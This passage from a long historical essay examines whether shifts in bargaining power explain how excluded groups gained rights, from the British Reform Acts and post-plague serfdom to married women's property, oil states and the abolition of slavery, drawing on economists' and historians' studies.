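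Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the reformers. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in Aidt and Franck's simplest estimates. The riots spread along roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so as a check, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots near a place from its travel time to Sevenoaks. Estimates from this method and from comparing similar constituencies were two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole gain. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

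This is good evidence that violence changed votes. It fits the causal claim less well, because the labourers who rioted, like most working-class men, still could not vote after the 1832 Act. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in their model a reform has no value as a commitment if the poor remain a minority of the voters. The reformed Parliament soon showed why when it passed the New Poor Law of 1834, which made poor relief harsher and set off another wave of riots.

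A defender of the revolution theory can reply that the Whigs gave the middle class the vote to keep it from joining the labourers, who would have needed its money and leadership for a revolution. This is plausible and fits Grey's remark that the gentry's power was nothing without the middle classes. It differs from the bargain in the model, though, because the labourers carried out the violence and the £10 householders gained the vote.

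Many writers on the threat of revolution quote another of Grey's remarks, that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. Even if their reading is right, the quotation is weak evidence of motive, because a prime minister who needed the support of frightened landowners had reason to describe his bill as a protection against revolution whatever his own motive was.

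Cox and colleagues accept that the riots increased support for reform but explain the connection differently. In 1830, England had almost no professional police outside London. Local landowners had to serve in volunteer cavalry or pay private associations to prosecute offenders, and the government had disbanded most of the cavalry in 1827 because it was rarely used. Riots made this system expensive. Yet the gentry had opposed a professional police force for more than a century, fearing that the Crown would use it against them.

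On this account, the Whigs removed that objection by weakening the Crown. In 1831 they put the monarch's civil spending under parliamentary control, and in 1832 they abolished many of the seats that the Crown and its allies among the great landowners could fill. In 1835 they gave towns councils elected by local taxpayers and required them to set up police forces. In the 81 towns with early figures, 23 per cent of town spending went to the police in 1837.

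Two findings connect these police forces to the Swing riots. In November 1830, members of Parliament for counties with more rioters were more likely to support the motion on royal spending that brought down the Tory government, but members for boroughs showed no such pattern. Later, towns near the riots spent about 35 per cent more per person on their new police than other towns, though this estimate is imprecise. The size of the county police budgets set a few years later had no clear connection to the riots.

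If Cox and colleagues are right, the labourers' ability to do harm left them worse off. In the bargaining example, the landowner would pay up to 30 bushels for a fence that made the labourer harmless, and a police force serves the same purpose. The group that posed the threat did not receive the right to vote, whether landowners wanted to calm the middle class or to control the poor.

### Party advantage and the Reform Act of 1867

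The next Reform Act gave the vote to some of the people the first had left out, raising the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and making working-class men a majority of the voters in every urban constituency. Lord John Russell had proposed reform several times in the 1850s, but the country was calm and the Commons saw no need for it. By 1867 there had been a sharp economic downturn and, in July 1866, a riot in Hyde Park. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the Commons accepted reform because of renewed fear of disorder.

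The main rival explanation is competition between the parties. In 1866 the Conservatives, led in the Commons by Disraeli, joined right-wing Liberals to defeat a Liberal reform bill because they thought it gave too many people the vote. The Liberal government fell, and the following year Disraeli passed a bill that went further than the one he had defeated. He may have hoped that grateful new voters would support his party.

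Acemoglu and Robinson reply that this would have been a strange plan. The Conservatives were strongest in the countryside, but the Act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties. The Conservatives then lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as unavoidable, and each wanted to write the bill to limit the damage to itself. Disraeli did keep more seats for the counties than the Liberals would have.

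Each explanation covers part of what happened. Public pressure explains well why both parties took up reform within two years, after Parliament had ignored it for more than a decade. It does not explain why Disraeli went beyond the bill he had just defeated, since people who concede out of fear should give no more than they have to. He led a minority government and needed Liberal votes to pass anything. So the distribution of seats in Parliament probably determined how many working men got the vote, even if unrest was the reason any of them did.

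The policies governments adopted after they extended the vote give the revolution theory some support. Taxes in Britain rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. This is roughly what the new voters should have wanted. But the tax figures cover sixty years and a world war, and employers also had reasons to want workers who could read.

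### Elites who gained from sharing the vote

Some theories explain the extension of the vote without a threat of revolution. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a majority of existing voters could gain from a larger electorate, because it makes politicians compete by offering public goods instead of favours.

Suppose a candidate can spend £1,000 on payments to voters or on a drain worth £4 to each person in town. In a borough with 100 voters, he can win by paying 51 of them almost £20 each, which is more than the drain is worth to them. With 1,000 voters, the same money gives a bare majority only about £2 each, so he does better by promising the drain. Most of the original voters may prefer the larger electorate, since under the old system any of them could be among the 49 who got nothing. As towns grew and disease spread, the drain became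 more valuable, which made a larger electorate more valuable too.

This theory explains why Victorian towns spent more on public works, and why an elite might widen the vote in a year without unrest. It is less convincing for reforms that the elite resisted until the last moment, as the Swedish Conservatives did in 1918. In the theory, the new voters have no power over the people who enfranchised them, so if it is right about a reform, the causal claim is wrong about that reform.

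Ansell and Samuels (2014), in *Inequality and Democratization*, attribute the expansion of the vote mainly to groups that were becoming rich. They argue that merchants and manufacturers feared the poor less than they feared a government that could seize or overtax their property. These groups wanted a parliament that could restrain the government, and they had the wealth to insist on one. This theory predicts that the vote will extend to the newly wealthy but no further. It fits the £10 householders of 1832 better than the revolution theory does, because it explains both why they gained the vote and why most of them were content to see labourers go without it. It still attributes the expansion of the vote to power, but to economic power rather than the power to riot.

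The theory has more difficulty with the later reforms. One right-wing Liberal warned in the 1860s that democracy would enable "the poor to tax the rich", and Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that middle-class people in Britain wanted workers to vote. Someone had to overcome their resistance. (Acemoglu and Robinson themselves put votes for British women down mostly to changed social values, since the women's campaign did not threaten revolution.)

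### The United States and later transitions

The revolution theory fits the early United States poorly, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American evidence as "more mixed". Land was cheap and white men were more equal in wealth than Europeans were, so their model would predict little unrest and a late extension of the vote. There was indeed little unrest, but by the 1850s almost every state had dropped the property requirement for white men to vote. Rhode Island is an exception, because it widened the franchise in 1843, the year after Thomas Dorr led an armed revolt there.

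The economic historians Engerman and Sokoloff attribute the American pattern to the need for settlers. New western states had plenty of land but too few people to farm it or pay taxes, so they offered the vote to attract more. Cox and colleagues place this among theories in which an elite grants the vote in exchange for resources it lacks. The explanation still depends on bargaining power, because the settlers could refuse to come, but it doesn't require them to threaten anyone.

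Free Black men could also have farmed the land and paid taxes, but few white legislators wanted to attract them. In 1821 New York gave the vote to most white men but required Black men to own property worth $250. Pennsylvania limited the vote to white men in 1838, and several western states tried to keep Black settlers out. A group can bargain by staying away only if the other side wants it to come, so prejudice helped determine who had bargaining power.

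More recent transitions to democracy raise a broader doubt about the revolution theory. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012) examined transitions between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between rich and poor in little more than half of them. In the others, foreign pressure or splits within the ruling group often mattered more. These findings show that a dictatorship can end without the poor threatening revolution, but they can't show what happened in 1832 or 1918, when few foreign governments were pressing anyone to hold elections.

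Elites may bring about democracy by mistake. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, points out that rulers who start with nearly all the power should be able to prevent a change that plainly harms them. After examining democratisations since 1800, he concludes that theories of deliberate choice, including the revolution theory, fit at most about a third of them. In most of the rest, rulers made mistakes while trying to keep power. They called elections they expected to win, started limited reforms they could not control, or ignored protests until it was too late.

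Some of these mistakes support the causal claim. A ruler who ignores protests and falls to a crowd has underestimated the strength of the excluded, which still explains what they gained. Other mistakes have little to do with the people who benefit. The online appendix to *Democracy by Mistake* cites Greece in 1974. The military government backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the Greek officers, unable to fight a war, handed power to civilians. Greeks regained free elections mainly because their rulers had misjudged the Turkish army.

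## Economic change and the rights of workers and wives

A worker who is hard to replace has some bargaining power even if he is unarmed and never riots. The economic version of the causal claim is that people gain rights when their labour becomes scarce or skilled, or so hard to supervise that threats cannot get it done well. This seems to follow from the bargaining example, in which the labourer's share depended on what the landowner would lose without him. But that labourer was free to refuse, whereas an employer who can use force may respond to scarce labour by stopping workers from leaving.

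### Serfdom after the Black Death

A serf was a peasant whom the law tied to an estate and who owed its lord unpaid work, dues or both. The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, killed at least a third of the population and left the survivors with plenty of land. In England lords competed for tenants, and serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500. East of the river Elbe, in Brandenburg, Poland and Bohemia, lords gradually took away peasants' freedom to leave and demanded more unpaid work, often several days a week.

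The English outcome fits the economic version well. Historians such as Michael Postan argued that vacant farms and urban workshops gave serfs somewhere to go (Naked Capitalism, *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion*, 2018). The economist Evsey Domar's argument in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) better explains the eastern outcome. If anyone can farm good land for free, a hired man will not accept less than he could make on his own farm, and a landowner who pays him that much has nothing left over. Landowners who do not work can't live off such land unless the government stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and non-working landowners cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

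His main example was Russia. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595. It could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land, which was worth little without peasants to work it. After 1552 many peasants left for newly conquered land along the Volga. Russia's peasants had been free in 1550, but a century later they were serfs. The richest nobles had favoured free movement because they could outbid the soldiers for labour. When Ivan the Terrible and then a period of civil war weakened those nobles, the peasants lost their allies.

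Domar admitted that his theory did little to explain why serfdom did not return to England after the plague. He suggested that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants would have wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. He also considered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400.

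Domar's account of how serfdom ends is a bigger problem for the economic version. Suppose a free worker produces 20 bushels and a serf, who has less reason to work hard, produces 15. The serf costs 5 bushels to keep. If a free worker's wage is 12, the lord keeps 8 bushels from him and 10 from the serf, so he prefers serfs. If a growing population pushes the wage down to 6 and nothing else changes, the lord keeps 14 from the free worker and has no reason to keep serfs. Domar writes that serfs in this position "become free provided they stay poor". He thought this fitted western Europe around 1300, when land was short and serfdom was already declining. If he was right, those serfs gained a legal right when their labour was cheap and they had little bargaining power.

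The historian Robert Brenner argued in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976) that the balance of strength between lords and peasants decided the outcome. He thought population could not explain it, because population had fallen in both east and west. Villages in western Germany had long managed their common fields and elected their own officers, which taught them to act together against a lord. Settlers had founded many eastern villages more recently, under the direction of lords' agents, and Brenner thought these villages had weaker common institutions. In the version reprinted in *The Brenner Debate* (1985), he complains that class structure tends to "creep back in" when historians apply explanations based on population. Domar's reference to divisions among English landowners is a good example of this.

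Brenner's version of the causal claim emphasises organisational power. It is circular unless the villages' strength can be observed before the outcome, and the historian Heide Wunder replied that eastern villages had communal institutions too. English serfs also needed less organisation than the theory might suggest. Their great revolt of 1381 failed, and serfdom declined over the next century largely because individual peasants moved away or bargained for better terms.

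*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer decides how much to spend on coercion, such as guards, patrols or friendly courts, and offers a wage that he pays only if the work succeeds. A worker who refuses the offer gets whatever he could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer does him before he escapes. More coercion therefore allows the employer to offer a lower wage.

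Employers who want more effort coerce more, because a worker who tries harder succeeds more often. A threat that lowers the wage for success saves the employer money each time the worker succeeds. If the threat lowers that wage by 10 shillings, it saves 8 shillings on average when the worker succeeds eight times out of ten, but only 3 when he succeeds three times out of ten.

Scarce labour raises food prices, which makes a worker's effort more valuable and coercion more profitable. It also raises what he could earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases if the value of his output rises by more than his potential earnings elsewhere. Suppose that before a plague a successful worker's output is worth 10 and his best alternative is worth 4, a gap of 6. If the plague raises these to 12 and 9, the gap falls to 3 and coercion declines. If it raises them to 14 and 5,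 the gap grows to 9 and coercion increases.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the case where the gap narrowed, because serfs there had towns to escape to. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted eastern grain. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the regions may have differed in other ways. For example, the plague hit the more urbanised west harder, according to the textbook chapter *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)*. Eastern towns were also weak partly for political reasons. In the 1440s, the ruler of Brandenburg broke Berlin's independence. A peasant's alternatives depended on what lords and princes had done to the towns. In the model, they also depend on other employers, because someone who escapes one coercive employer may end up with another.

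The best quantitative evidence comes from a single serf society, Bohemia. Klein and Ogilvie used data from 1757 on more than 11,000 villages there and found that lords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker. All the villages were under broadly the same laws, so differences in national politics can't explain the result. The finding supports Domar's view of what lords wanted, but it cannot show why Bohemian lords could get what they wanted when English lords could not.

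### Skilled work and the criminal law

The economic version's claim about skill also needs a qualification. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a skill protects a worker if he can take it elsewhere, but makes him worse off if it is useful only to his present employer, because it makes coercing him more profitable. A coerced worker therefore has reason to learn a portable trade and to avoid getting better at his current job.

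The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea observed that slavery was common in work that takes effort but rare in work that takes care, and he thought this was because fear makes people work hard but not carefully. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation is that careful work depends on job-specific skills, which coerced workers avoid learning. Some galleys used free crews because their arrangement of oars required skilled rowers. On either explanation, an employer may reward his workers instead of threatening them, but he can do so without giving them any legal right. Roman slave owners, for example, often offered skilled slaves money or the hope of freedom while continuing to own them.

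Employers in industrial Britain used a milder form of coercion. Under the Master and Servant law, a worker who left before his contract ended committed a crime, and magistrates could send him to prison with hard labour for up to three months. An employer who broke the contract usually faced only a civil claim. A miner under contract for 25 shillings a week, for example, might well stay even if he could earn 35 at another pit, because he could be imprisoned for leaving.

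If employers used the law to hold on to scarce workers, prosecutions should have increased when business was good. Naidu and Yuchtman tested this in *Coercive contract enforcement* (2013), using changes in the prices of each county's products. They found that booms in textiles, iron and coal led to more prosecutions. After Parliament removed the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers.

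*Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) makes the finding about prosecutions less certain. It reproduced the original results, but they held in only half of its additional tests. They were sensitive to a comparison with prosecutions for other offences, which matters because a boom might bring more arrests of every kind, and to allowing for year-to-year changes specific to each region. The theory is still reasonable, but the statistical evidence is moderate at best.

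The votes of organised workers seem to explain the repeal better than the scarcity of labour does. Trade unions had campaigned against the law since the 1860s, and the Reform Act of 1867 had given many of their members the vote. In the election of 1874 the unions questioned candidates about labour law, and the new Conservative government changed it the following year. By then the boom in coal and iron had ended, so employers had less need of the law and workers had less economic power than in 1872. Scarcity may still have contributed indirectly, because the high wages of the boom had probably helped the unions to grow.

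### Employers who wanted schools

Employers sometimes supported rights they expected to profit from. In *Das Human-Kapital*, Galor and Moav (2006) argue that British manufacturers came to want public schools because machinery raised the value of educated workers. Galor and Moav offer this explanation as an alternative to theories in which the elite made concessions to avoid a revolution.

Their argument depends on who could pay for schooling. Poor parents could not borrow against their children's future earnings, and a manufacturer who paid for a school might lose its pupils to a competitor. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that firms would be setting up schools so "that others may reap the benefit". Taxes solved this problem by making every firm contribute. Manufacturers also had a reason to support schools for everyone, because teaching many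 children a little added more skill in total than teaching a few a great deal.

The timing of the growth in schooling partly fits an economic explanation. In 1841 only 4.9 per cent of male workers had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the government spent very little on schools. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers dominated only 10 of the 90 classes of goods, which alarmed many of them. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 per cent in 1855 to 25 per cent in 1870, mostly before working men could vote. But in 1869 the government still paid only a third of the cost of schools, so fees and charity must have paid for much of this growth.

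Galor and Moav also looked at how members of Parliament voted on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created publicly supported secondary schools. Members from counties whose industries used more skilled labour were more likely to support it. The vote is an awkward test of the theory because the Act also used local taxes to support Church of England schools, and many members probably cared more about that.

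Landowners had less to gain from educated workers, who might leave for the towns. In *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions*, Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008) found that education spending in the early twentieth-century United States was lower where land ownership was more concentrated. This is useful support because the theory predicts a conflict between two groups of rich people, which a theory about fear of the poor gives no obvious reason to expect.

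### Married women's property

Under English common law, a wife's wages and movable property belonged to her husband, and he controlled her land. Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and extended this to nearly all their property in 1882. Most American states passed similar laws between 1839 and 1920. In most cases only men could vote for the legislators who passed these laws, so women's voting power does not easily explain them.

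Rick Geddes and Dean Lueck, in *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (2002), argue that husbands' legal right to their wives' earnings had become less valuable by the time they gave it up. A wife who keeps nothing that she earns has little reason to earn much. Her husband can watch her work on a farm, but he can't easily do so if she works in a town, and he loses more income from her lack of effort as wages rise. He may then be better off if she owns what she earns. They studied American states between 1850 and 1920 and found that reform tended to come earlier where people were wealthier, cities were larger and more girls went to school.

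A husband who wanted his wife to keep her wages needed a law because she had no good reason to trust his promise. He or his creditors could take the money later, and the common law did not recognise most contracts between husband and wife. A statute made the promise credible, much as the vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of reform.

In *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt assume that every man would like his own wife to have no rights. But he wants other men's wives to have rights, because his daughters will be among them. He also wants his children to marry educated people, and families spend more on schooling when wives have more say, because mothers in the model care more than fathers about children's welfare. The law has to treat all wives alike, so he must weigh these gains against the loss of control at home.

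Suppose a man values his control over his wife at 10 and the protection reform would give his daughters at 4. If schooling has little economic value, having better-educated sons- and daughters-in-law may be worth only 3 to him. He would then gain 7 and lose 10 from reform, so he opposes it. If new technology raises the 3 to 8, he gains 12 and loses 10, so he supports reform even without any threat or refusal from his wife.

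Fathers did worry about their sons-in-law. Long before 1870, wealthy English families paid lawyers to put a daughter's property in a trust that her husband could not control. It is harder to show that schooling changed men's minds about the law, because schools, cities and campaigns for women's rights all grew at the same time. Men may also have come to believe that the old law was unjust. Some early statutes had other purposes. Mississippi's 1839 law, passed after the financial panic of 1837, dealt mainly with enslaved people whom a wife owned and kept creditors from seizing them for her husband's debts.

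### Extracting more and being worth including

Economic change can help an excluded group through two mechanisms that are easy to confuse. The group may become able to get more from the people above it, as English peasants did after the plague. Or those people may gain by including the group even if it can't press its case, as the husbands do in Doepke and Tertilt's model. The earlier bargaining example can show the difference. A owns the land, B works it, and they split any surplus over their alternatives equally. The right is B's right to leave, which lets him earn 20 bushels elsewhere.

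| | Joint product | A's alternative | B's alternative | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B may not leave | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| B may leave | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| B may leave and works better as a result | 140 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

If the right only improves B's bargaining position, A loses 10 bushels and should oppose it. If the right also raises output to 140, A gains 10 and should support it without any pressure. A breaks even if output rises to 120.

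Historians can often tell from the dominant group's behavior whether it granted rights under pressure or because it expected to benefit. Employers who prosecuted workers during booms were resisting pressure for concessions, while manufacturers who asked for schools expected to benefit from wider education. Both motives can contribute to the same reform, since people who become more productive usually also become harder to replace.

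Inclusion fits the causal claim less closely, because a useful group can gain rights without having to withhold anything. Its usefulness helps explain those rights, but its bargaining power may not. A dominant group that grants rights for this reason will also tend to grant only those that benefit it. Prussia, for example, made schooling compulsory in 1763 but did not give its people control of the government for another century and a half.

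### States that live from oil

A government that can sell oil needs less of what its people produce. If taxpayers gain political rights because the state needs their money, oil should weaken their position. A government that raised most of its revenue from automated production would be in a similar position. In Kuwait, for example, merchants provided much of the ruling family's income before oil. In 1938 they set up an elected council to limit the emir's power, but he dissolved it within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal argued that once oil money arrived, the rulers could afford to make the merchants rich in return for their staying out of politics.

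Michael Ross tested the general claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and region. He found some support for three explanations: oil states could keep taxes low and spend generously, they could pay for stronger security forces, and their people did not move into the skilled jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise.

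Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that this mostly compares different countries. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it exported oil, and whatever made it a monarchy might still be keeping it one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they collected records, some going back to 1800, and asked whether countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. In general they did not, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958 while it was one of the world's largest oil exporters.

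Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record combines two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and received far more of the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy after this change but not before. The reply is reasonable because the theory concerns a government's income, not the oil under its territory. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, much of it from the Middle East.

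In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Benjamin Smith and David Waldner conclude that oil has no general tendency to prevent democracy. They argue that particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa produced lasting authoritarian governments there, and that other scholars mistook this regional pattern for a worldwide one. If they are right, oil money may have helped some rulers in the region stay in power, but a government's need for taxpayers explains much less about political rights than Ross's original results suggested.

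## The abolition of slavery: profit, revolt and conviction

Slaves in the Americas had less bargaining power than almost any other group that later gained legal rights. They could not vote or lawfully leave, their owners could flog them for refusing to work, and their work was often very profitable. Yet France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and again in 1848, Britain in 1833 and the United States in 1865. If shifts in power explain who obtains rights, slavery should have lasted as long as it was profitable, so a defender of that explanation has to show either that it had stopped being profitable or that the slaves had more power than they seemed to have.

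### Whether Britain gave up a declining system

The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that British slavery had become unprofitable. In his account, profits from slaves and sugar helped finance British industry. After American independence the sugar islands declined, and manufacturers who wanted cheap sugar and open markets came to see the planters' protected trade as a burden. He thought humanitarians won once their cause suited the new industrial interests.

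Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that slavery was as valuable as ever to Britain when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and that public mobilisation forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), give figures that support him, some of them from his own work. British ships carried a rising share of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic (52 per cent between 1791 and 1805), and British colonies grew a rising share of the world's sugar (55 per cent in 1805–06).

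Planters could face ruin even as their output grew. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) uses sugar prices and estimated slave prices from the Jamaica Archives to argue that planters had produced too much and were in financial crisis just before 1807. Planters also said at the time that they were in crisis. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, told the Commons in May 1833 about a colonial declaration of utter ruin from 1804, when the slave trade was still legal.

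A sugar glut might explain why some established planters wanted fewer slaves to reach their competitors' new plantations, but not why Parliament banned the whole trade over the planters' objections. A glut is also different from the long decline that Williams described. Kaufmann and Pape's figures imply that British colonies produced about 170,000 tons of sugar in 1805, and Stanley put West Indian sugar exports in 1831 at 3,787,000 hundredweight, or about 190,000 tons. The great fall in output came after Parliament freed the slaves.

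Most historians now accept that Drescher refuted the claim of decline before 1807. A review in The New York Review of Books said that *Econocide* "undercut a vital part of the Williams thesis", but that Drescher had not clearly separated profitability from the colonies' deeper economic weaknesses. Other parts of the thesis have found more support. Heblich, Redding and Voth found in 2022 that British districts with more slaveholding wealth industrialised faster, and Wright (2020) defends Williams's view that British industry no longer needed slavery by the nineteenth century.

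Wright extends the point to American cotton. Unlike sugar, cotton needed no large investment in equipment, and farms of any size could grow it efficiently, so without slavery, free farmers would have settled the same land. Cotton prices returned to their pre-war level after two decades of war, abolition and Reconstruction. If he is right, slavery could enrich its owners even though almost everyone else could manage without it. This helps explain why British planters found so few allies, but it probably doesn't explain why abolitionists campaigned against slavery for decades.

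### Saint-Domingue and the French reversal

The slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had much more power than they appeared to have. They numbered about half a million, against some 30,000 white people and roughly as many free people of colour. They rose in August 1791. By 1793 France was also at war with Britain and Spain, and Spain was recruiting rebel leaders, among them Toussaint Louverture. The French commissioner in the north, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, needed soldiers, and in August 1793 he declared the slaves there free. The National Convention in Paris extended the decree to every French colony in February 1794, and Louverture soon left the Spanish and joined the French.

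This order of events fits the causal claim closely. French legislators proclaimed in 1789 that men are born free and equal in rights, then left colonial slavery in place for more than four years. Many of them may have believed in equality throughout, but they acted on it in the colonies only when they needed the rebels' support.

The events of 1802 to 1804 are even better evidence. Peace with Britain in 1802 let Napoleon send large forces across the Atlantic. A law passed that May kept slavery in the colonies Britain was handing back, and French troops defeated Black soldiers in Guadeloupe and restored slavery there. When the news reached Saint-Domingue, Black officers who had been serving France turned against it. Fighting and yellow fever destroyed the French army, and Haiti declared its independence on 1 January 1804, after thirteen years of struggle by the count in Readex's *Envisaging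 Freedom on the Eve of Emancipation*. People in both colonies had held the same legal right to freedom since 1794, but only those in Saint-Domingue kept it, because they were able to defend it.

Marques, in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, disputes some historians' conclusion that slave revolts generally brought about emancipation. Slaves had rebelled in antiquity and the Middle Ages without ending slavery, and he points out that no revolt preceded the emancipation laws of most Western countries, unless one counts revolts that happened decades or centuries earlier. He also warns that officials often used torture to extract confessions of slave conspiracies, so historians can easily count revolts that nobody had planned.

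The second French abolition shows why the dates matter. A new republican government decreed emancipation in April 1848, after the February Revolution in Paris. Slaves in Martinique rose in May, before the decree arrived, and the governor freed them at once. The decree was to end slavery in each colony two months after officials published it there, so the revolt brought freedom forward by more than two months. But the revolt cannot have caused the decree, which France had already issued. In 1794, by contrast, the revolt came first and France plainly needed the rebels' help, so Marques's argument is less convincing for that abolition.

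### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

No revolt forced Britain to ban its slave trade in 1807. Abolitionists had gathered about 390,000 signatures in 1791–92, a number equal to almost a fifth of adult men. The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France then made every reform look dangerous, and the French decree of 1794 made abolition seem revolutionary. So the slaves' victory in Saint-Domingue may have delayed the British ban.

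According to Kaufmann and Pape, by 1806 the navy had won at Trafalgar, a new government wanted the bill, and Napoleon had restored slavery, which let British abolitionists present their cause as patriotic. Only about 30 members of the Commons were committed abolitionists, and only 20 to 36 reliably defended the planters. The rest could approve a popular measure that required them to give up less than reforming Parliament would have.

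Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and about 1.8 per cent of national income a year, counting the cost of emancipation in Britain's own colonies. Naval, legal and diplomatic spending made up only 0.05 percentage points of this, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09. Most of the remainder was trade that Britain gave up or lost to competitors. (The items in their table add up to 1.95. The excess equals the item for lost exports to West Africa, so they may have meant it as part of the loss from the slave trade.)

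The estimate is probably too high, because merchants and ships that left the slave trade could earn something elsewhere. Even so, it is hard to find a profit that would explain the campaign. The West African naval bases were far from Britain's main trade routes, and the patrols led to disputes with France and the United States. Some supporters, such as the 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, expected to lose exports to Africa.

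Kaufmann and Pape attribute this willingness only partly to altruism. Most Britons thought slavery wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but few acted against it before the 1780s. The push to end it came mainly from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, whom the law barred from universities and various offices. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which owned two slave plantations in Barbados, as parts of one corrupt system, and they saw ending slavery as part of saving England.

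The Dissenters also had votes. After the Reform Act of 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, while the gap between the main parties was only 4 to 16 per cent of the national vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. A government that abandoned the patrols risked losing office. Kaufmann and Pape therefore think that the balance of power in British politics mattered most. The Dissenters' votes explain why ministers listened to them, but not why they wanted the patrols, since the Africans whom the patrols saved from slavery in Brazil had no power to help or harm them.

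In 1846 Parliament began to equalise the duties on foreign and colonial sugar, which made slave-grown sugar cheaper in Britain, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year. Parliament nevertheless rejected a motion to withdraw the African squadron in 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the squadron's patrols and found that principled opposition to the slave trade best explained support for keeping them. Also in 1850, Britain fought a short undeclared war against Brazil, which then enforced its ban on slave imports.

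### The Jamaican revolt and the Act of 1833

The slaves had a larger part in Britain's decision to free them. On 27 December 1831, after tens of thousands of Jamaican slaves had stopped work, rebels set fire to sugar estates in the north-west of the island. Making Freedom's *Jamaica Rebellion* reports that over 60,000 people were involved and that about 900 slaves and 14 European planters died. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, estimates that around 500 slaves were killed. Unlike in Saint-Domingue, the troops and the planters' militia defeated the rebels within weeks.

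Ward nevertheless holds that Parliament abolished slavery in 1833 because of the revolt, to prevent further disorder. Some speeches in the debate support him. In June 1833 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, said that Jamaica was close to insurrection and that the House had to decide whether the slaves would gain freedom by law "or otherwise", as Hansard records. Stanley had told members in May that they could not keep news of their debates from the slaves, so "you cannot recede".

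But there had been large revolts in Jamaica in 1760, Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823, and Parliament had freed nobody in response. By 1833, however, the British public was pressing for emancipation. Abolitionists had made it an issue in three general elections, and voters had elected between 140 and 200 MPs pledged to support it. In May 1833 petitions arrived with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Stanley himself began by citing this pressure, saying that it came from sincere religious feeling and that no minister could venture to disregard it.

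The revolt and the campaign also strengthened each other. Ward used Jamaica's slave registers to check whether worsening conditions had provoked the revolt. Deaths exceeded births by a growing margin, but mainly because the last people brought from Africa were ageing. Slaves born on the island were replacing their numbers by the late 1820s, and most of the estates that later rebelled had had fewer runaways than average. He concludes that the slaves rebelled because they had heard that British abolitionists were demanding immediate freedom, and because Baptist congregations, which had unusually independent slave leaders, gave them a way to organise.

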